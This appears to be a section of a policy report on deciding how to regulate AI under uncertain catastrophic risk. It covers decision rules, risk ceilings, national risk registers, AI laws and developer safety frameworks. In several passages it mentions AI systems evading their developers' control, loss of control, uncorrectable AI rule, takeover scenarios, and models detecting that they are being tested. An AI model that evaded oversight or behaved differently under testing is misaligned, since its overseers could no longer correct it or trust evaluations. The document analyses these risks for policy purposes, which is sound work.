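| "Black" | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| "Red or yellow" | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| "Black or yellow" | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which implies that P(red) > P(black). The same people often prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

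These choices break the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", which holds that a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes they share. If the ball is yellow, "red" and "black" both pay nothing and the other two bets both pay $100, so the possibility of a yellow ball should not affect either choice. Ellsberg reports that Savage himself, after thinking it over, wanted to keep choices that broke the principle.

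Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they do not expect it to happen. Later experiments have generally confirmed this pattern when people stand to gain. In some experiments where people stood to lose, however, they preferred the unknown odds, so the urn experiments may not show how people feel about catastrophes.

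### Is it irrational to avoid unknown odds?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that it is, because it leads to choices people would find embarrassing. Someone who judges every bet by its lowest possible chance of winning would have the preferences above, because "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the mix, while "red or yellow" might have only a 1/3 chance.

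Now suppose this person will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between those two bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the person will switch to "red or yellow". Before the person learns anything, that bet is worth only $33 at worst, compared with $67 for the original plan of betting on "black or yellow". The person should therefore pay up to $33 to avoid learning a relevant fact.

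Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people learn to avoid unknown odds in ordinary life, where someone else may have rigged them, and then misapply the habit to urns in experiments, which nobody has rigged. Their explanation is consistent with caution about misuse, because attackers look for weak defences and an official who plans for an unfavourable case is responding sensibly to an opponent.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, reply that inventing a probability can be irrational too. In one of their examples, a government must decide whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. If a 90% chance would justify war and a 20% chance would not, the government could hardly defend picking 90% just to have a number. Savage's principles require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, so someone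 who is certain that smoking is harmless and ignores all evidence against it can satisfy every one of them.

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that some decisions have no perfectly rational answer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that cautious rules can go wrong over a series of decisions, but they do not supply the missing probability.

### Worst cases and regrets

Suppose an official must decide whether to restrict a new technology. The table gives illustrative results in billions of dollars.

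| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −10 | −30 |
| Allow | 0 | −100 |

If the chance of danger is *p*, restricting has an expected value of −10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or −10 − 20*p*. Allowing has an expected value of −100*p*. Restricting is better when 80*p* > 10, that is, when *p* is above 12.5%.

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, needs no probability. The official finds the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here the official would restrict, because −30 is better than −100. The statistician Abraham Wald considered this approach generally reasonable when a probability is missing or unknown.

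Savage proposed a rule based on regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same state of the world. If the technology is safe, restricting has a regret of 10 and allowing has none. If it is dangerous, restricting has no regret and allowing has a regret of 70. The official picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again restricting.

The rules part ways if allowing a dangerous technology costs only $31 billion.

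| Rule | Allowing costs 100 if dangerous | Allowing costs 31 if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Restrict if *p* is above 12.5% | Restrict if *p* is above 91% |
| Best worst case | Restrict (−30 against −100) | Restrict (−30 against −31) |
| Smallest maximum regret | Restrict (10 against 70) | Allow (10 against 1) |

In the right-hand column, an official who follows the worst-case rule gives up $10 billion if the technology is safe in order to save $1 billion if it is dangerous, even if the chance of danger is one in a million. The rule also fails when options share a worst case. If extinction is possible with or without a restriction, the two options tie under the rule, even though the restriction might halve the chance of extinction.

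The regret rule avoids the $10 billion mistake but has the odd flaw that an option the official rejects can change the choice between the others. Suppose the official adds a total ban to the right-hand case, with a result of −50 if the technology is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. The ban's maximum regret is 50, so the official rejects it. But the best result in the dangerous state is now −10, which raises the maximum regret to 20 for restricting and 21 for allowing. The official would now restrict the technology instead of allowing it.

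### Judging by the least favourable probability

Officials often know something about the chance of danger without knowing it exactly. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, propose a rule for that situation. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities, calculates an option's expected value under each one, and judges the option by the lowest result.

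If the chance of danger in the original table is between 1% and 20%, both options have their worst expected value at 20%. Restricting is then worth −14 and allowing −20, so the official restricts. If the range is 1% to 10%, restricting is worth −12 and allowing −10, so the official allows. A range of 0% to 100% gives the same answer as the worst-case rule, and a single probability gives the same answer as ordinary expected value.

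Unlike the worst-case rule, this method can explain Ellsberg's results. Ellsberg noted that all the bets in each comparison have the same best and worst payments, so a rule that uses only those payments rates them equally. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions acts as if following their rule. One condition, on hedging, requires that someone indifferent between betting on red and on black like tossing a fair coin to choose the colour at least as much as either bet. The coin toss gives a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains.

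The main difficulty is deciding which probabilities belong in the set. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. If an official used those as the ends of the range, only the 20% would affect the choice. One alarming estimate can therefore settle the decision, so the official needs a reason for including it.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards an official could apply to the set. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability, and "subjectively rational" if it does at least as well under the least favourable one. With a range of 15% to 40%, restricting meets both standards. With a range of 1% to 20%, it is only subjectively rational, the weaker standard, and an official who restricts should say that the choice reflects caution as well as evidence.

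### Testing a policy against many futures

Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then choosing the best policy for it.

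Officials and analysts first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The analysts then use a computer model to test a policy hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, and use statistics to find what the cases where it fails have in common. The officials change the policy to deal with those failures, weigh the cost of the changes, and test the new version.

RAND applied the method to a water agency in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water but left out climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures up to 2030, varying the climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate.

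The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs. In the costly futures, rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that reached underground stores fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. When any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

If the agency checked supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large, the failures fell to about 30, with no change to the plan's first steps. The agency chose this approach and also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan, because they did not have to agree on a forecast.

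The analysts chose futures to cover the range of assumptions, not in proportion to their likelihood, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. An official still has to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing.

RAND also studied the US terrorism insurance programme, where the chance of a very large attack was unknown. Analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that two had the most effect on taxpayers' costs: the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that the programme would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about Congress, over a wide range of attack probabilities.

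Both studies relied on a model that linked choices to results. Analysts have no comparable model of how a society would respond to an AI system that escaped human control. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) instead rated how much different government capabilities would help in written scenarios covering loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks and the concentration of power.

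Under most of the decision rules Mengesha and colleagues tried, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, containing a deployed AI system came first. It met that test in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4%. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, so the study is better evidence that the method is workable than that this ranking is right.

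### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and regulators have a cautious rule called the precautionary principle. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) state that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when an activity could do significant harm and delay might have irreversible consequences. They argue that the principle is part of international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that lawyers still dispute its exact meaning.

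The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, objects to the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. If the principle forbids any choice that might cause serious harm, it can forbid both acting and not acting. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. Caution can't remove the risk, because babies may die whether or not the official adds the vaccine.

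In the table about restricting a technology, the worst-case rule's answer depends on which risks the official includes. Suppose the technology, if safe, would also prevent a disaster costing $110 billion. Restricting a safe technology would then have a result of −120 instead of −10. The worst case would be −120 for restricting and −100 for allowing, so the rule would favour allowing. If the official considered only the technology's own dangers, the same rule would favour restricting.

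Sunstein proposes a narrower form of precaution, the "anti-catastrophe principle". When an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may give special weight to avoiding the worst case. They should also consider what the precaution costs, what new risks it creates, and how much it would improve the worst case. In the original table, restricting the technology costs $10 billion if it is safe and improves the worst case by $70 billion, so the principle supports restriction. If allowing the technology cost only $31 billion in the worst case, restricting it would improve that case by $1 billion, and the principle would give restriction little support.

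This version answers the objection that precaution forbids everything, but officials still have to judge which outcomes count as catastrophic and whether the evidence is too weak for even a rough probability. The principle is also hard to apply when either choice could lead to catastrophe. For example, advanced AI might help someone start a pandemic or help scientists stop one.

### What information is worth

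An official may be able to learn more before deciding. If the chance of danger in the original table is 20%, the best choice without further information is to restrict, with an expected value of −14. An official who knew the truth would allow a safe technology, with a value of 0, and restrict a dangerous one, with a value of −30. The expected value would then be 0.2 × −30 = −6, so a perfect test would be worth $8 billion.

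The value of a perfect test depends on how close the decision is. It peaks at $8.75 billion when the chance of danger is 12.5% and the two options are equally good. At 1%, the test is worth only $0.7 billion, because the official would probably allow the technology anyway.

Waiting is one way to get information, and it is most valuable when a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose the official can restrict the technology for a year at a cost of $1 billion, and research during that year will reveal whether it is dangerous. If it is safe, the official then allows it, and the result is −1. If it is dangerous, the restriction stays and the result is −30. With a 10% chance of danger, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × −30 = −3.9, compared with −10 for allowing the technology now and −12 for restricting it permanently.

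Waiting is better than allowing the technology whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.4%, far below the 12.5% needed to justify a permanent restriction. A small risk can therefore justify a pause but not a ban. Waiting would lose this advantage if the official could allow the technology immediately and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble without lasting harm.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

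In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this problem for a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, some industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power.

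People in the model become more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. If the starting chance that the technology is disastrous is μ, and a disaster would arrive at a rate λ per year, the chance after *t* quiet years is:

μe^(−λ*t*) / (μe^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and assume that if it does, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and 3.3% after 40.

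An industry should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Let *Q* be the new technology's output divided by the old one's, and let μ now be the current chance of a disaster. With the paper's baseline assumptions, the condition is:

*Q* − 1 > μλη × [1/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

Here η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, δ is the damage as a multiple of its output, ρ is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. In an industry where δ is 3, η is 50%, ρ is 4%, *g*ₒ is 2% and *g*ₙ is 2.6%, the gain after 20 years is 0.13 and the expected loss is 0.44, so the industry should wait. After 40 years the gain is 0.27 and the expected loss is 0.19, so it should switch.

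Industries where a disaster would do less damage switch earlier. If damage ranges from one to five times output, adoption across all industries takes about 40 years on the best path. It takes almost 60 if the new technology grows at 3.8% a year. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits people can enjoy over a long future.

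That surprising result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage counts for 500 times its first year's amount when growth is 3.8%, and 71 times when growth is 2.6%. If the discount rate is 6% and the other numbers stay the same, the condition above gives full adoption after about 24 years with fast growth and 31 years with slower growth, so faster progress calls for faster adoption.

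The argument for gradual adoption is more robust than the figures of 40 and 60 years. In this model, unregulated companies usually adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or barring it from the most dangerous industries until people know more.

### When delay does harm

In this model, people learn just by waiting, because every year without a disaster counts as evidence of safety. Such years are weaker evidence for AI because the systems keep improving, so an official learns little by waiting unless researchers use the time to run tests. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that early use might help people learn how to use a technology safely. In that case, people could learn more from trials in a few low-risk industries than from a general pause.

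Delay can also cost lives. If the year's restriction in the earlier example kept a medical treatment from patients, and this raised the cost of the restriction from $1 billion to $10 billion, waiting would require a 12.5% chance of danger, the same as restricting permanently. Deaths during a delay are as irreversible as deaths from a disaster, so irreversibility on its own does not favour waiting.

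The economist Joshua Gans finds that, in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without holding back technologies that prove harmless. But it gives a company little reason to avoid a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed its assets, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim damages. Liability therefore suits fraud and ordinary accidents better than the largest risks.

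Governments can also lose by waiting to prepare. *Radical Optionality* describes a dilemma in which early rules for AI may be badly designed, while late ones may come after the chance to govern it has passed. It recommends building the capacity to govern now, whether or not strict rules turn out to be necessary. A government that has already trained inspectors and passed emergency powers can wait for better evidence before using them, with less risk of then acting too late.

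## Risk ceilings and national risk registers

Many institutions deal with dangerous activities without adding up all the costs and benefits. Some set a risk ceiling, a limit on the probability or scale of harm above which an activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. Governments also keep registers that rank national dangers, so officials know which to prepare for.

### Limits on accidents at hazardous sites

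The simplest ceiling limits the risk to any one person. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, calculates that an extra 1 in a million chance of death each year shortens an average life by one day. A limit at that level protects each neighbour of a chemical plant but does not account for how many might die together. A plant with a 1 in a million chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 1,000 neighbours would meet the limit.

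Some regulators therefore also limit large accidents directly. Engineers estimate the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least *n* people, usually with fault trees and event trees, and repeat this for different values of *n*. The graph of the results is called an FN curve, and it should stay below a limit line:

highest allowed probability = *C*/*n*^α

*C* is the limit for accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. For industrial sites in the Netherlands, *Flood risk evaluation* gives a *C* of 10⁻³ and an α of 2.

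| Deaths (at least) | Highest allowed probability per year | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

If α were 1, the last column would be the same in every row. With an α of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. A plant with a 1 in a million chance of killing 100 people has the same expected deaths as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten, but the first plant's risk is ten times the limit.

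The usual reason for the steeper line is that the public especially dislikes large accidents. Dutch policy does not apply this reasoning consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, notes that cost-benefit analyses of the country's flood defences count every death equally, however many people die at once.

A steep line also guards against fat tails. Suppose a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a fatal accident, and the death toll follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4. The site's risk is one-hundredth of the Dutch limit for one death, but it exceeds the limit for accidents that kill more than about 2,150 people.

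A ceiling can require far more spending than cost-benefit analysis would. A site exactly on the Dutch line would cause about 0.0016 deaths a year on average. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the whole risk would be worth about $16,000 a year. Yet a site slightly above the line is unacceptable even if making it safer would cost millions.

TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that national limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and questions the merits of the Dutch limit because it is so restrictive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch limit for the same accident is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter.

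The Dutch limit applies to each installation separately, so ten sites at the limit together carry ten times the risk of one. A ceiling on each AI model would likewise not limit the combined risk from all models.

### Reducing risk below the ceiling

British law also requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, divides risks into three regions. A company must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a risk in the middle region, it must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable. For a risk low enough to be broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice may be enough.

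Since a 1949 court case, "reasonably practicable" has meant that a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a measure halves a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 20 people. It saves 0.001 lives a year, worth $10,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure if it cost $15,000 a year. But if "grossly out of proportion" means more than three times the benefit, the company must pay up to $30,000 a year for it.

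HSE values this approach because it sets a goal and lets companies choose how to meet it, but the approach still depends on estimating the risk. For an AI catastrophe that killed a million people, the Dutch formula would allow a yearly probability of only 1 in 10¹⁵. No safety argument could establish a figure that low, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger.

### How the UK register scores risks

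The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. The register is the public version of a more detailed internal assessment and covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

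They then give the scenario two scores from 1 to 5. The likelihood score is 1 for a chance below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2% to 1%, 3 for 1% to 5%, 4 for 5% to 25%, and 5 for anything higher. The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security. The two scores place each risk on a grid called a risk matrix. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen in which up to half the population falls ill scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

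Panels of outside experts challenge the assessments. Common scales let officials compare floods, power cuts and attacks. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of essential services, so the country can still be prepared even if a ranking is wrong.

### How a matrix can mislead

Wide bands can put risks in the wrong order. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* describes an earlier edition of the register, in which "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in losses. The table uses only the death threshold, and its four risks are invented.

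| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 900 | 4 | 4 | 216 |
| B | 6% | 1,100 | 4 | 5 | 66 |
| C | 0.9% | 1,100 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 0.15% | 10 million | 1 | 5 | 15,000 |

The matrix places B above A, although A has more than three times the expected deaths. It places D below both B and C, although D has far more expected deaths than the other three combined. The top impact band has no upper limit, so the matrix cannot distinguish 1,100 deaths from 10 million.

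Officials also assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. If an accident and an attack each have a 0.4% chance of happening in any year, the accident has a 2% chance over five years and scores 3 for likelihood. The attack has a 0.8% chance over two years and scores 2. An official using the register to compare misuse with other dangers should first convert their likelihoods to the same period.

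Excluding extreme scenarios can also remove much of the expected loss if the losses have a fat tail.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the internal assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials also cannot plot a new risk on the matrix if they cannot quantify it.

Ranking a risk correctly doesn't guarantee good preparation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The government now also assesses 23 national response capabilities, and it can do this without knowing which disaster will come next.

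### Where AI stands in the register

The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage, rather than an "acute" one that needs an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks and explains that assessments based on probability work less well for them. The chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, job losses, cyberattacks and the possible design of biological weapons, but gives no likelihood score.

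The same analysis covers fraud, also without a score, so the official with one budget can't use the register to compare fraud with an AI catastrophe. The register does score acute events that AI could make worse, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, and officials must explain how chronic risks affect those events.

Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits job losses better than loss of control, which could become an emergency within hours. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister's reply, on Parallel Parliament, was that AI was already classified as a chronic risk. The guide to the register's July edition keeps that classification.

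The government has since begun preparations that do not need a likelihood score. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government is also considering how to better protect essential services from loss of control.

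### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives California's threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law counts serious injuries along with deaths, and all the harm must come from a single incident. The AI model must also have done one of three things:

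- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person did them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first passed a bill with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law.

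The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" but sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for a risk to qualify. Developers of the most advanced models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

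| Harm | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A biological weapon made with expert-level help from AI kills 60 people | Included | Included |
| The same weapon kills 40 people and seriously injures nobody else | Left out | Included |
| An AI agent acting alone carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage to property | Included | Included |
| Criminals closely direct an AI tool in the same attack | Left out | Included |
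| Thousands of separate frauds with cloned voices cost $5 billion | Left out | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |

SB 53 therefore leaves out most of the misuse that people already report. The complaints the FBI links to AI describe many separate crimes, usually directed by a person.

California's two thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. If a life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, half the financial threshold. In the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, the death threshold was worth 100 times the financial one.

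Neither American law sets a maximum probability like the Dutch one. SB 53 applies to "foreseeable and material" risks without stating how likely a risk must be to count as material. The law requires developers to explain how they assess such risks, but does not set a level of risk at which they must stop.

The EU Code goes further on method, calling on developers to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* objects that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on them. One developer could build a detailed attack model, another could fill in a table of broad risk bands, and both could argue that they had complied.

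### Why developers set limits on capability

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers made safety commitments, and several have since published frameworks. Most of these set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to cause a disaster. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add protections or delay release.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than California's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a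 model could do severe harm unless it has further safeguards.

The main reason to base thresholds on capabilities is that developers can test for them before release. The probability of a disaster also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well others would defend against it, which no laboratory test can measure. Mengesha and colleagues describe the thresholds as tripwires rather than forecasts. A developer can decide in advance who will act and how, without predicting when a model will reach the threshold.

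*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* objects that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. In the earlier attack example, each attempt succeeded with probability 0.0005. Suppose one AI model raises this to 0.002, but safeguards let only 20 attackers a year use it. Another raises it only to 0.001, but 200 attackers a year use it. The first adds 0.03 successful attacks a year and the second adds 0.1. A threshold set at three times the original chance of success would restrict only the first model.

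The wording can also be vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which have no number attached. Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether the 1.4-fold improvement estimated from the laboratory trial is meaningful. Test scores are imperfect evidence because a model may detect that it is being tested, and a test becomes uninformative once most models pass it.

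Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ between developers and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A developer under pressure from rivals has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. These can cover safeguards and conditions of use as well as capability. They do not usually estimate how likely or large a harm would be, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends including risk models in their evidence.

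### Who would set a ceiling on probability

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* outlines a system closer to the one for hazardous sites. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. For the worst outcomes, the paper also proposes guarantees like those in nuclear power and aviation, which do not depend on a probability, but nobody can yet give them for current AI systems.

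A ceiling would still require a reliable estimate of the risk. If the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is constant until 2100, the concerned forecasters' 20% works out to about 1 in 350 a year and the sceptics' 0.12% to about 1 in 64,000. A ceiling of 1 in 5,000, the British limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people, would forbid the technology on the first estimate and allow it on the second. The Dutch line, extended to the death toll of an existential catastrophe, would forbid it on both.

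The level of the ceiling is a political choice. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* argued that the British government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which AI risks society accepts. The first gap the committee listed in the UK's rules was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

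## The argument for putting misuse by bad actors first

A ceiling on the risk of an AI catastrophe needs an estimate that nobody can yet defend. An official could avoid this problem by spending first on stopping people who use AI to steal, extort and attack. Supporters of that order make five claims, which do not depend on one another:

- Officials can test whether policies against crime work.
- People will do serious harm with AI before AI does it alone.
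- Defences against human attackers already exist, and many also limit worse disasters.
- The public can check the reasons for such policies.
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present victims.

### Testing whether a policy works

Suppose a bank holds large payments to new recipients for a day. It applies the delay to 50,000 customers chosen at random and leaves another 50,000 alone. Over the next year, 400 customers in the first group and 500 in the second lose money to fraud. The difference of 100 is more than three times what chance would typically produce. At $5,000 per fraud, the delay saved $500,000, and the bank can compare that with what the delay cost. If the delay had made no difference, the bank could have dropped it.

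An official can't use this test for a rare catastrophe, because many years will probably pass without one whether or not a measure works. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that the unknowns also multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) objects that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Nobody can learn about a new kind of disaster by trial and error. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual rate at about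 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trial to support them.

Supporters of the evidence claim can reply that those engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Price accepts that AI researchers are further removed from the danger they describe. But the reply doesn't justify putting measures against fraud ahead of every measure against catastrophe, because officials can test parts of the latter too. An inspector could send disguised orders for dangerous DNA to the companies that make it and count how many get through. The evidence claim supports measures that officials can test, whatever harm they address. It is also no reason to give special priority to AI-assisted pandemics, which are misuse but of which there is no record.

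### Whether a rogue human comes before a rogue AI

In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely than a rogue AI to cause any given harm, and to cause it much earlier.

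The claim is plausible for a pandemic. To start one alone, an AI system would need the skill to design a virus, a goal that led it to do so, a way around human control, and a way to get the laboratory work done. A terrorist already has the goal and can physically do the laboratory work, and may lack only the skill. An AI system good enough to supply that skill should therefore arrive before one that can do everything itself.

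This reasoning works only if somebody wants the harm. The table applies it to several cases.

| Harm | Who would want it | Would a human probably cause it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and extortion | Many people | Yes, and people already do |
| A pandemic that kills millions | Very few people | Probably, if one of them gets enough help |
| Seizure of a country's government | Some politicians and officers | Probably |
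| Permanent rule by AI systems that nobody can correct | Almost nobody | No clear reason to think so |

A would-be dictator might use AI to seize a country but would not want to lose control of the AI. Hardly anyone wants human extinction, but someone who wanted a smaller disaster could cause it by mistake.

Lazar and colleagues define the rogue human more broadly than this table does, to include people who use AI negligently or recklessly. A company that carelessly released a system it could not control would then count. The wider definition covers more disasters but makes the claim less useful for setting a budget. Swoboda and colleagues find this weakness in a related argument they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, people have other reasons to correct those failings, and takeover scenarios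 therefore need few resources of their own.

They answer that any technological disaster involves a human failing if one traces the decisions back far enough, which makes the premise true but uninformative. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. They also suggest a possible exception, in which separate groups of researchers each act sensibly but produce results that combine into something dangerous.

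Even if attacks by bad actors come first, defenses against them need not be funded first. Preparation for a danger ten years away should be funded now if it takes fifteen years, while preparation for one two years away can wait if it takes six months. Lazar and colleagues thought that most people who signed the statement expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so this is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2023.

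A better reply is that early attacks can make later disasters more likely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes such a sequence in a July 2026 personal essay for Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* In his scenario, terrorists use AI in a damaging but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and reserves new models for laboratories and national security. China then begins a secret programme, and each side fears that the other will strike first. Preventing the first attack could prevent the rest. This is only a scenario, and Barak gives no probability for it.

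### Defences that work against several dangers

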